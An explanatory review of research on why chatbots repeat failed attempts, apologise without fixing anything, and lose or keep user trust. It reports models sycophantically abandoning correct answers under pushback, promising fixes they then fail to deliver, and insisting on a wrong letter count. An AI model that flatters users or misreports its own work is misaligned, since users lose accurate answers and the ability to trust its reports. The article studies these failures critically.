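Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a simple mathematical model of retries by agents. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀. Every later attempt has the failed ones in its input and succeeds with a lower probability, *p*₁. The chance of succeeding within *K* attempts is:

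*P* = *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀) × [1 − (1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)]

Yang analysed figures that the company Verdent had published for its coding agent. The agent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the figure for three attempts would be 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. To match the real result, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure (*p*₁) has to be 11.3%.

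Yang then treats each attempt as eight steps that must all succeed. On that assumption, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on a retry. Yang attributes the increase to contamination by the earlier failures.

The formula is correct, but the data don't support that explanation. Yang reports that the model fits to within 0.001, but a close fit was guaranteed because the model has one adjustable number and only one result to match. A simpler explanation is that the problems left after the first attempt are the hard ones. An agent might solve three-quarters of the problems easily and have little chance with the rest, however clean its input.

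Yang's own comparison suggests that difficult tasks can lower the success rate of retries even without contamination. Another coding agent, USEagent, started afresh each time, so its input contained no failed attempts. It solved 33.2% of problems at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. By Yang's formula, each retry succeeded about 7% of the time, roughly a fifth of the first-attempt rate. Yang acknowledges that difficult tasks explain this gap, but does not separate their effect from that of contamination in the Verdent figures.

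The paper also concludes that clearing the input before a retry always helps, which follows from its assumptions that old failures lower the chance of success and that a cleared retry is as good as a first attempt. In Gumaan's deletion test, the model mostly repeated its mistake even with a cleared input.

### Does it happen in large models?

Wrong answers in the input also affect larger models, though the size of the effect varies a great deal. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted different proportions of errors in models' earlier turns and measured their accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose. Among models that did not reason before answering, even large ones were affected.

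In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote artificial conversations in which the user asked a question several times and the model appeared to have given the same wrong answer each time. When the models then answered the question once more, accuracy fell by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning problems and, after five planted mistakes, by 36% on coding problems.

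Seven smaller models answered difficult science questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. After ten planted mistakes, 75–99% of the models' wrong answers matched the planted one. Random guessing among the wrong answers would match it about 33% of the time.

A correct or harmless answer earlier in the conversation can also make the model's next replies less varied, which matters to a user who wants a fresh version of a text. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each of a set of open-ended questions 50 times, it wrote about 49 different replies per question. When the conversation already contained five copies of one reply, it wrote about eight different replies.

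The user in the artificial conversations never complains, whereas the lamp seller says that the draft is too long. This difference from an apology-and-retry loop is important because a model that sees someone accept the same answer five times has some reason to give it again.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that situation. They gave reasoning models a problem with a wrong draft solution and told them to check the draft before solving the problem. The table averages results across four sets of competition maths problems, 60 problems in all.

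| Model | Accuracy without a draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The two strongest models lost so little that chance could account for some of it. GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong draft on one of the four sets. These results may differ from Nam and colleagues' because of the instruction to check the draft, more time to reason, or the different models and problems, but neither study tested which.

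The weaker models' accuracy still fell on most tasks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and told them not to copy it. Some models recovered well if they had identified the draft as wrong themselves, but GPT-OSS 20B often did not. When that model revised its own answers repeatedly, its accuracy gradually declined. Taking the most common answer from several independent attempts improved its accuracy.

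Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the new answers resembled the wrong drafts, using a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one into another. Models that had seen a wrong draft wrote solutions closer to it than models that had not, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong. This is the best evidence here that a model can reuse a failed attempt's approach without copying its text.

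Removing the influence of old drafts has a drawback, because a correct draft usually helps. The researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to start over whenever it found an error. After this training, it did better when given wrong drafts but made less use of correct ones.

With newer models, an accurate note about a mistake can work better than a cleaned-up history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The task was to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. The researchers stopped another agent's work at 319 points where it had already saved a wrong value, edited its record in different ways, and had the two models continue. They measured how many of the next two or three squares needing attention ended up correct.

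| What the record contained | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| The original history plus an uninformative note | 51% |
| The original history plus a note identifying the error and giving the right value | 66% |
| A false history in which the agent had already saved the right value | 44% |

The last two versions both contained the right value, so copying whatever was in the record can't explain why one helped and the other hurt. The false history made the correction look finished, although the wrong value was still in the grid. The comparison isn't perfect, since the note also differed in position and apparent author. Most runs used all 24 permitted steps, so the limit may have affected the results.

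The study measured success on the task, not corrective gain, so it doesn't show whether a failed action still makes these models more likely to repeat it. It does show that they can benefit from a clear correction while the mistake is still in the history. It also shows that clearing the history is risky when an agent has changed something outside the chat. If the lamp seller's chatbot has already saved a 57-word description to the shop's website, starting a new conversation won't remove it.

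## Why do chatbots apologise without changing anything, or contradict themselves?

A chatbot's apology is weak evidence that its answer has changed. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had scripted users object to answers from 14 models. The models kept their original claim in 58.7% of replies with an apology and 68.1% of replies without one. Models can also drop a correct answer because the user objects, and they occasionally keep a wrong answer that the user has just disproved.

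### Apologising and keeping the answer

The researchers used 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, which asked for facts, explanations or advice. After each model answered, the scripted user objected to the answer itself, its evidence, the model's competence or its right to give advice. The objections came in three strengths, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". This produced 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies, and a language model labelled how the original claim was treated in each reply.

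| What the model did with its claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Kept it | 65.0% |
| Modified it | 18.4% |
| Abandoned it | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with a different claim | 1.5% |

The models deferred to the user far more in tone than in content. In 85% of replies, the model validated the user, for example by apologising or agreeing, and it openly pushed back in only 2.3%. One model said the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. When the user said this didn't seem correct, the model told the user they were right, gave 1989 again and apologised for the error.

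About a third of the replies (32.7%) contained an explicit apology. At the study's average rates, out of every 1,000 replies, the model would change its claim in some way in 135 of the 327 with an apology and in about 215 of those without one. Someone who treated an apology as the sign of a change would miss about 61% of the changes and wrongly expect a change in 192 replies.

Models apologised more often when the user sounded more annoyed, in 22.5% of replies to mild objections, 33.1% to medium ones and 42.4% to strong ones. Alnasser and colleagues report no corresponding rise in revised claims. The stronger objections contained no more information about what was wrong, so the extra apologies were a response to tone.

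The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 apologised, they kept their claim more than 85% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B dropped theirs more than half the time when they apologised, so an apology from one of these models is somewhat better evidence of a change.

The chatbots were often right to keep their claims. The scripted users gave no evidence for their objections, and two judge models rated about 96% of the first answers to the factual questions as correct. In the Berlin Wall example, the chatbot was wrong to apologise because its date was correct. The researchers could not check explanations and advice this way, which make up almost three-quarters of the scenarios, because those questions have no single correct answer.

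The percentages are also more precise than the labels behind them justify. The judge agreed with a human annotator about apologies 97.2% of the time, but it had much more trouble telling a kept claim from a modified one. On replies where two human annotators had agreed about the claim, the judge chose the same one of the four labels only 44.9% of the time. It matched them 85.2% of the time on whether the model had kept or dropped the claim. The finding that models kept at least part of their claim in about 83% of replies is therefore more reliable than the 65% figure.

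None of the study's questions involved a word limit or a layout. Unlike the scripted complaints, the lamp seller's is correct and includes the actual word count, which gives the chatbot something to act on. The study can't show how often a chatbot that apologises for a 57-word description then writes one of 50 words.

Sometimes a model changes its explanation without changing the outcome. Magnus and colleagues describe a conversation from November 2024 in which a user asked DuckDuckGo's chatbot, running a Llama model, for links to its sources. It said it couldn't provide them and apologised for the inconvenience. Asked why, it mentioned copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a source, and repeated the apology. When the user said these excuses made no sense, the chatbot withdrew them, said its training data contained no web addresses, and apologised for the confusion, but still provided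 no links.

### Giving up a correct answer

Alnasser and colleagues open their paper with an illustration in which a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK. When the user calls this completely false, the model apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh, which is wrong.

In an older experiment, reported in *Are you sure?* (2024), Laban and three co-authors challenged models' answers with that question. According to Alnasser and colleagues' summary, models reversed their answers about 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Accuracy can fall by less than the reversal rate because some reversals correct a wrong answer and others replace one wrong answer with another.

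Sharma and colleagues offered an explanation the same year in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy to be a general property of models trained on human preferences, and traced it partly to biases in the preference data. If raters sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, preference training rewards agreement. Such training could also lead a model to apologise without changing its answer, since an apology pleases the user, but the study is not evidence for this.

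The newer results are more mixed. Across the 14 models, chatbots replaced a claim outright, as in the London example, in only 1.5% of replies. Abandonment ranged from 0.8% of replies for GPT-5.2 to about 40% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The gap is partly between a recent large model and an old small one, but size is a poor guide, since Qwen2.5-7B is about as small as the DeepSeek model and abandoned its claim in about 1.8% of replies. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers placed in their top tier, was among the three models that kept their claims least often, and it was much more likely than average to defer to the user. These differences most likely come from how each company trained its models, though the study did not examine the training.

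(There is a small inconsistency in the paper about GPT-5.2. It states that GPT-5.2 helped to write the questions and did not answer them, but also lists GPT-5.2 among the models tested.)

The claims that models abandon aren't necessarily correct, however. Advice accounts for 45% of the scenarios, and models often responded to objections by referring the user to a professional. This happened in 57.3% of replies about health advice and 49.4% of replies about legal advice, compared with 5.7% for factual questions. In one example, a model had suggested painkillers such as ibuprofen to someone who had migraines three or four times a week. When told this could cause real harm, the model apologised and said that migraines this frequent needed a professional evaluation. This counts as abandoning the original claim, but the new advice may well be better.

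Models also react differently to the same objection. When the user said that the advice could be harmful, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 percentage points less often than usual, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 19.9 points more often. GPT-5.2 almost never abandoned a claim, so it presumably softened its advice instead. When the user questioned the evidence, models tended to keep their advice more often, by 9.4 points, perhaps because the objection prompted them to defend it.

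A single model can both stick to its answers too firmly and give them up too easily. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), cited by Alnasser and colleagues, found that models are overconfident in their first answer but overreact when someone contradicts them. Which tendency is stronger may vary from one exchange to the next.

### Three e's in "seventeen"

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes an extreme example of a chatbot sticking to a wrong answer. In a video from September 2026, a content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter "e" appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT said three, spelled the word out correctly, and said three again, although the answer is four.

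Husk kept objecting, and ChatGPT kept spelling the word and repeating its answer. After about the fifth spelling, it said "Alright" and stopped talking. Husk asked whether this meant it agreed, and it replied, "No, it's still three."

Counting letters is difficult for a model that reads tokens, which could explain the first wrong answer. It doesn't explain the later ones well, because by then ChatGPT had listed the letters several times. The wrong answers building up in the conversation history could also have encouraged a repeat, like the ones that Nam and colleagues planted, though here ChatGPT produced them itself. No one has tested either explanation on this conversation.

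ChatGPT had also indicated to Husk that it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1. GPT-Live-1 can pass questions to a more powerful model, but it didn't do so in the video. When Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger this, the employee called it a "good point". ChatGPT would probably have got this answer right if it had sent the dispute to the stronger model.

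The exchange could have happened without any intention to deceive, though Landymore describes it as an attempt to gaslight the user. The same firmness would have been welcome if the count had been correct. When one model in the Alnasser study was told that it was wrong about oxygen being element number 8, it responded firmly that it had made no mistake, which was correct. Users can't tell from the tone alone whether a chatbot is right, so they have to check the answer, which is easy with the letters of a word and much harder with legal advice.

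### Gemini calls itself a disgrace

In summer 2025, Google's Gemini went to the other extreme with some users. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) collects several examples, all from people who had given it technical problems it couldn't solve. One user posted a reply in which Gemini wrote that it was quitting and was clearly incapable of solving the problem. In another, it called itself a failure and "a disgrace to my family", then repeated "I am a disgrace" over and over.

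Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called this an "infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. His description fits models' tendency to repeat sentences already in the text, which could turn a few lines of self-criticism into a loop. The article gives no cause for the first self-critical line, and it describes a handful of users, so the loops may have been rare.

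These replies contain far more remorse than a normal apology and are less useful. "I am a disgrace" gives neither the user nor the model any information about the fault in the code. Gemini also mentions a family, which it does not have, and the obvious source of that phrase is text that people wrote about themselves.

Gemini's later statements about its own behaviour were no more reliable. When the article's author asked about the replies, Gemini answered that it didn't experience self-criticism. When told that it had been posting such replies, it acknowledged them and the news coverage, and gave Google's explanation that a looping bug was the cause. That answer was probably accurate, but Gemini could have taken it from the coverage, so it isn't independent evidence about the cause.

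### The seahorse emoji

The best-explained case of repeated self-correction involves the seahorse emoji, which chatbots can't produce because Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to each character, doesn't have one. Get Info's *Long time no sea* reports that one did once exist outside Unicode. In September 2025, users noticed that asking ChatGPT for the emoji could set off a string of wrong emoji and corrections within a single reply. *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) traces its origin to a 6 September post showing ChatGPT 5 failing in this way.

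Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, investigated the problem in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* Vogel used the logit lens, a technique that shows what a model would write if it stopped calculating at an earlier layer.

The first mistake is to treat the seahorse emoji as real. In a passage quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggests that models may have learned this from the many people who believe the emoji exists, or may have generalised from the other sea animals in Unicode. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

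The second mistake happens when the model tries to write the emoji. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes an explanation that it credits to Brian Huang. Before choosing a token, the model builds a long list of numbers, called a vector, that represents what should come next. It compares this vector with the one for each token in its vocabulary by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results (the dot product). The higher a token's total, the more likely the model is to choose it. For a seahorse emoji, the model builds a vector that roughly combines "seahorse" with "emoji".

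To see what goes wrong, imagine a vector with only three numbers, which stand for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji". Suppose the model's vector is (1, 1, 2).

| Candidate | Its vector | Dot product with (1, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 2) | 5 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 2) | 5 |
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 2) | 6, but not in the vocabulary |

If a seahorse emoji existed, it would be the best match. Since it doesn't, the model writes a fish or a horse. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, and an emoji may take several tokens, but the principle is the same. This step doesn't check whether the best available match is a good one.

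Once the model has output the fish emoji, the emoji becomes part of its input, and the model can detect that it isn't a seahorse. Van der Meulen's hypothesis, reported in Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*, is that a correction is then the most likely continuation, because people's writing contains many statements followed by a correction. The correction leads to another attempt, in which the model builds much the same vector and outputs another wrong emoji. This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the account of the missing token.

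The corrections in these replies are often accurate. The model writes a fish emoji, states that it is a fish, and then writes something else that isn't a seahorse. Being able to recognise a mistake in finished text doesn't make the model able to avoid it while writing. The lamp seller's chatbot has a similar problem with word counts, although a 50-word description is possible. The only good reply to the emoji request is that there is no seahorse emoji.

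Models can take that way out, but not consistently. In *Is there a seahorse emoji*, a poll by the company Opper, all six models voted that the emoji exists. Claude Opus 4.5 stated that Unicode had added it in 2020, produced a squid, acknowledged the mistake, and concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji. Its recorded vote was still "Yes". In another Opper poll, *is there a seahorse emoji and if so show it*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 answered correctly. Mistral Large produced a shark, an octopus and a blowfish, acknowledged that each was wrong, and still maintained that the seahorse was in Unicode.

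Claude Opus 4 is older than Opus 4.5, so progress alone doesn't explain the difference between the polls. The polls used different wording, and one answer from each model is too little to measure reliability.

### Is it an apology at all?

Whether a chatbot can apologise depends partly on what counts as an apology. Magnus and colleagues start from the philosopher Nick Smith's 2008 book *I Was Wrong*, which lists twelve features of the most serious kind, the "categorical" apology. Among other things, the person apologising acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility, has the standing to accept it, regrets the wrong unconditionally, feels sorrow or guilt, and commits to reform. A rote apology, such as a bank's recorded message about the wait to speak to someone, is at the opposite extreme.

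A chatbot can manage the first of these. If it correctly writes that a draft was seven words over the 50-word limit, it has acknowledged the facts. Committing to reform is much harder. Smith requires the offender to "reform and forbear from reoffending over her lifetime" and to show it by resisting temptations to do the same again. An apology doesn't alter the model's weights, and a chatbot that promises to respect the word limit may break it in the same message. It can also promise to follow a procedure and then skip it, as some agents in Shin's tests did.

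The company behind a chatbot is better able to reform than the chatbot is, because it can change the product. Kilpatrick's statement that Google was working on a fix for Gemini's loops came closer to meeting Smith's condition than anything Gemini wrote about being a disgrace.

Smith means his list as an ideal, and many sincere human apologies fall short of it. A chatbot's apology that falls short could still be an apology, so Magnus and colleagues make two further arguments.

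One explanation is that apologising is an act performed by speaking, like an umpire's decision, and requires a speaker with the right standing and attitudes, who regards the wrong as their own. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of first-person sentences, but repeating such sentences doesn't create first-person beliefs. Similarly, a person who hears someone else say "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry, not that they are angry themselves.

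Williams and Bayne (2024) argue that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are at least somewhat belief-like. Magnus and colleagues are sceptical, but reply that even if a chatbot had beliefs about the world, it could still lack the self-awareness that an apology requires. Their argument would be weaker against a future model that could reliably recognise its past actions as its own.

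Their other argument is moral. Accepting an apology means treating the other party as accountable for what they did and able to change on purpose. A chatbot that apologises for whatever the user complains about, justified or not, resembles a person who says sorry just to smooth things over, except that on this view the chatbot wants nothing. Even if it does better next time, the improvement doesn't result from a decision that the apology expressed.

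A user might reply that none of this matters, because they can treat the text as an apology whatever it is. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has defended a similar idea, that chatbots' statements are part of a game of make-believe. People can use Orion's belt to find part of the night sky without believing in a giant hunter. In the same way, a user can pretend that a chatbot is asserting something and come away with a claim about the world that they can check.

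Magnus and colleagues accept this for statements but reject it for apologies. Pretending that a chatbot is sorry leads only to more pretend facts about it, such as its regret and good intentions, and doesn't direct the user to anything outside the pretence.

They allow an exception for a system whose apologies are informative, for example because it apologises more after worse mistakes or doesn't apologise when it has made none. The 14-model study suggests that most current models don't meet this standard, since they apologised more when the user objected more strongly and sometimes apologised for correct answers. But a model can partly meet it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 apologised, it was more likely than not to have conceded something to the user, even if its original answer was right.

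Another point in favour of the make-believe reply is that a polite fiction may make a frustrating exchange more pleasant. Magnus and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which people judged a robot more competent and likeable after it apologised. But users may mistake the politeness for a sign that the problem is fixed.

The lamp seller can also use Mallory's distinction to read these messages. "The last draft had 57 words" is a statement about the draft that the seller can check with a word counter, whereas "I'm sorry" contains nothing to check.

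## Do repeated failures and apologies drive users away?

Repeated failures lower people's trust in a machine and sometimes make them give up on a conversation, but there is little evidence that they make people stop using chatbots. The lamp seller could give up after the fourth draft, write the description by hand, and still return to the same chatbot the next morning to translate an email. Few studies have directly measured whether people abandon a conversation or stop using chatbots. Researchers have instead asked people which apology they prefer, had them rate robots made to fail, and counted the messages students send in the week after a chatbot apologises.

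### Apologies that come with a fix

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three styles of chatbot apology in an online experiment with 162 people to find out which ones users like. Three of the researchers had already argued that a chatbot's apology indicates nothing about its future behaviour.

Participants read short conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot making a mistake. In one, it gets the time of a booking wrong. In another, it cites an article that doesn't exist. In the third, Alice says she likes problem-solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. Participants then chose which of two possible replies they preferred.

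| Style | What the chatbot wrote about the booking error |
|---|---|
| Rote | That it was sorry |
| Explanatory | That it was sorry and had not accounted for the time zone |
| Empathic | That it was so sorry and realised the mix-up might have caused confusion and inconvenience |

Explanatory apologies won overall, followed by empathic ones, but the order depended on the mistake.

| Mistake | Result |
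|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory beat empathic, and empathic beat rote |
| Gender bias | Empathic beat both of the others, which did not differ significantly |
| Invented citation | No significant differences |

About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but 12% of those who rejected one thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. People who chose the rote apology mostly liked it for being short. Those who enjoyed small talk with chatbots were more likely to prefer empathic apologies.

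None of this tests the apology-and-retry loop, because every apology came with a successful fix. The researchers deliberately left out failed repairs and used the same correction for all three styles. Alice always replied that the new answer sounded right and thanked the chatbot. The lamp seller's equivalent would be choosing between three apologies that each came with a correct 50-word description. The chatbot stuck to its mistake in only one conversation, which the researchers used to check whether participants were paying attention. No version had a fix without an apology, so the experiment can't show that an apology adds anything to a correct answer.

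Ashktorab and colleagues asked people how they would react to each of three chatbot mistakes. Participants rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), one about being angry and one about not using the chatbot again. The combined averages were 3.69 for the invented citation, 3.43 for the booking error and 3.27 for the biased suggestion. All three are a little below the midpoint, and the differences could be due to chance. The averages don't separate anger from quitting, and they describe imagined reactions to a single mistake.

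Users may stop using a chatbot even if they aren't angry with it. One participant wrote that they wouldn't be angry about the invented citation, because it was only one mistake, but probably wouldn't use the chatbot again because they would expect another. By that reasoning, a second and third failure should matter a great deal, since they confirm the expectation.

(The paper also reports a measure called "future use intention", which was highest after the booking error. The underlying question asks whether people would trust the chatbot to be right next time. Someone could answer no and carry on using it, checking each answer.)

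### Robots that fail more than once

The closest experiments on repeated failure involve robots. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made several mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The study had 240 participants (University of Michigan School of Information, *Robot*, 2023).

The work took place in a simulated warehouse, which *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes in more detail. A person and a robot have to process ten boxes as a team. The robot presents each box, and the person checks its serial number against a display. The team gains a point for each correct box and loses one for each incorrect box, and a visible clock shows how long they are taking. The robot's mistake is to present the wrong box, which wastes time even if the person catches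 it.

After three mistakes, no response had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness, and denials worked worst. The researchers divided trustworthiness into ability (being skilled at the task), integrity (being honest and principled) and benevolence (acting selflessly). Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief in the robot's benevolence, but not in its ability or integrity.

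The split between benevolence and ability makes sense, because an apology may persuade someone that a machine is on their side but gives them no reason to think it can do the job. The lamp seller, for example, might not trust the chatbot to count to 50 even if they found it courteous and well-meaning.

Robert interpreted the result as support for the adage "three strikes and you're out" and as a possible limit on when trust can recover. But the experiment doesn't establish a limit at three. As Esterwood acknowledges, it measured trustworthiness only once, so it can't show whether the same apology would have worked after the first mistake. A related experiment in the same warehouse measured trust after each of three mistakes and found that the robot's responses made a significant difference only after the second, which doesn't fit a simple pattern in which apologies work at first and then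 lose their effect.

Timing may be part of the explanation. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that a robot that keeps making mistakes may not leave enough time to rebuild trust before the next one. A chatbot that repeatedly fails and apologises leaves even less time, because the next failure comes in the same message as the apology.

A newer experiment used a physical robot and came closer to separating apologies from fixes. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people each solve six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot worked on the first puzzle and failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth. Each time, it either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick up a piece and carried on as if it had.

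Each participant saw the robot react in three ways, once each:

- It ignored the failure.
- It said something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to make any necessary fixes.
- It named the failure and apologised. If it had misplaced or dropped a piece, it also corrected the mistake.

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure. It changed little after that, and whether a failure was the second or the third made no significant difference. The study included only three failures, with successful puzzles in between.

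When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, apologising led to more trust than silence, whether or not the apology came with a fix. Leaving out the fix did not significantly reduce trust. When the robot froze, its reaction made no significant difference, perhaps because the problem had already passed.

This encouraging result may not apply to a chatbot that apologises but can't correct its work. The robot admitted that it was unsure and left the fix to the person, whereas the lamp seller's chatbot claims to have written exactly 50 words. No participant heard the same unhelpful apology three times in a row. With only 54 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate advantage for the apology with a fix.

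Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an earlier, less encouraging experiment by Nesset and colleagues. In it, a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure at all. This is much more like the lamp exchange, in which the chatbot offers "exactly 50 words" and delivers 54, so the user has both the error and the false promise as reasons for distrust.

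Tabatabaei and colleagues also compared participants who saw the same failure three times with others who saw three different ones, a mixture like the one the lamp seller faces. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants rated the robot as less intelligent when the second failure was of a different kind, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure.

People may find predictable faults easier to live with because they can plan around them. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more over time, as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small adjustments. A seller who knows that a chatbot usually overshoots by a few words can ask for 45 and trim the result, so losing some trust in its counting gives them no reason to leave.

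### Students who came back after an apology

Unlike ratings, chat histories can show whether people return. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at a public university in the north-eastern United States, with 10,536 messages in 1,631 conversations from December 2022 to January 2024.

Two researchers read a sample of 1,882 messages and developed 42 categories, such as code writing, frustration and apologies. GPT-4o then gave every message in the collection one label. The researchers compared its labels with human ones on 100 messages from each of five broader groups. Agreement was lowest, but still reasonably good, for ChatGPT's behaviour, the group that includes apologies, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

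They then used the number of messages in each category in one week to predict how much the student would use ChatGPT in the next. The method was linear regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each category:

next week's interactions = baseline + *b*₁ × *x*₁ + *b*₂ × *x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the count for one category, in standard deviations above or below its average. Each *b* is the difference in next week's interactions when that count is one standard deviation higher and all the other counts are the same.

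| Category in the previous week | Coefficient (*b*) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT apologised | 30.75 |
| Student asked to apply a theory or formula | 17.52 |
| Student asked for help editing text | 9.15 |
| ChatGPT gave a wrong or inconsistent answer | −9.37 |
| Student asked for clarification | −10.00 |
| Student expressed frustration | −11.93 |
| ChatGPT stated that it could not do something | −12.03 |
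| Student corrected or reworded a request | −12.62 |

Apologies were the strongest positive predictor of use in the following week, even though an apology usually means that something has gone wrong.

Ammari and colleagues argue that students can tolerate ChatGPT's errors if it admits and corrects them, and that completing the repair matters more than the number of errors. They attribute this to "repair gratification", the satisfaction of having a failed exchange put right. They connect it with research suggesting that a pleasant surprise can improve people's opinion of a partner more than routine good behaviour does, and argue that students don't expect a chatbot to admit fault.

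Some conversations fit this account well. When ChatGPT gave the mean of a set of scores as 11, one student asked whether it should be 12.167. ChatGPT apologised and confirmed the student's figure, and the student went on to the next question. Another student spotted that ChatGPT had marked three statements as true but reported the total as two. ChatGPT apologised and gave the right total, and the student thanked it.

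In the contrasting case, the student who had corrected the mean was trying to find the sequence of numbers that would solve a puzzle written in assembly code, a low-level programming language. The student kept reporting that ChatGPT's suggestions did not work. ChatGPT apologised, reinterpreted the code and offered another explanation, which also failed. It apologised in 15 of the conversation's 91 turns but never produced a working solution, and the student did not return to the topic.

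This is an apology-and-retry loop, except that the student wanted a correct answer and had not set a constraint on its form. It shows that counting apologies is misleading, because a count treats those 15 apologies the same as the single one that came with the correct mean.

### Does completed repair explain the result?

It is reasonable to think that people value a completed repair, but the statistics can't confirm it because the apology category doesn't record whether a fix followed. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge this and caution against treating the coefficient as the effect of any particular number of apologies.

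The category is broader than apologies with and without a fix. In one of its examples, ChatGPT apologises for confusion and then explains that it can't provide citations. In another conversation, ChatGPT gave the right answer to a statistics question at first, but the student insisted on a wrong one. ChatGPT changed its answer several times under this pressure, and its final reply apologised and gave the wrong answer. If GPT-4o labelled that reply as an apology, it contributed to a coefficient that the researchers interpret as the value of repair.

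They also compare the apology coefficient with the one for applying a theory, and conclude that an apology "is worth more than a correct first answer". The comparison doesn't support that, because the theory category describes what the student asked for, whether or not ChatGPT answered correctly. The study has no category for correct first answers.

The categories also tend to appear together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. A failed exchange can produce an inconsistent answer, a reworded request, a frustrated message and an apology in quick succession. A regression can then give one category a large positive coefficient and the others negative ones that mostly cancel it out.

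Suppose that a student has a bad week, in which apologies, corrections, frustration and inconsistent answers are all one standard deviation above average. Using the published coefficients, the combined effect on next week's use is:

30.75 − 12.62 − 11.93 − 9.37 = −3.17

The model therefore predicts about three fewer interactions the following week. If requests for clarification also rise by one standard deviation, the prediction falls by another ten. The predicted increase of 30.75 interactions applies only to the unusual week in which apologies rise and nothing else does.

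Heavy use is another explanation. Someone who sends 200 messages in a week gives ChatGPT many more chances to apologise than someone who sends five, and is likely to send many the following week too. Holding the other counts constant should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it. Ammari and colleagues note that a slower-changing cause, such as a period with many assignments, could raise both apologies and later use.

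A few heavy users could also strongly influence the results. Students averaged 45 sessions each, but the standard deviation was 66, so some must have used ChatGPT far more than the rest. An extra 31 interactions in one week would be more than a tenth of the about 293 messages the average student contributed over the whole period.

A better test would label each apology by whether a correct answer came with it, then compare different weeks for the same student. If fixing the error matters, apologies with a correct answer should predict more use than usual for that student, and other apologies should not.

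### How long the students stayed

Ammari and colleagues also studied what predicts how long a student keeps using ChatGPT. They used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event such as death or relapse, and here the event was "disengagement". The model gives each predictor a hazard ratio, and a ratio below 1 means that students with more of that behaviour took longer to disengage.

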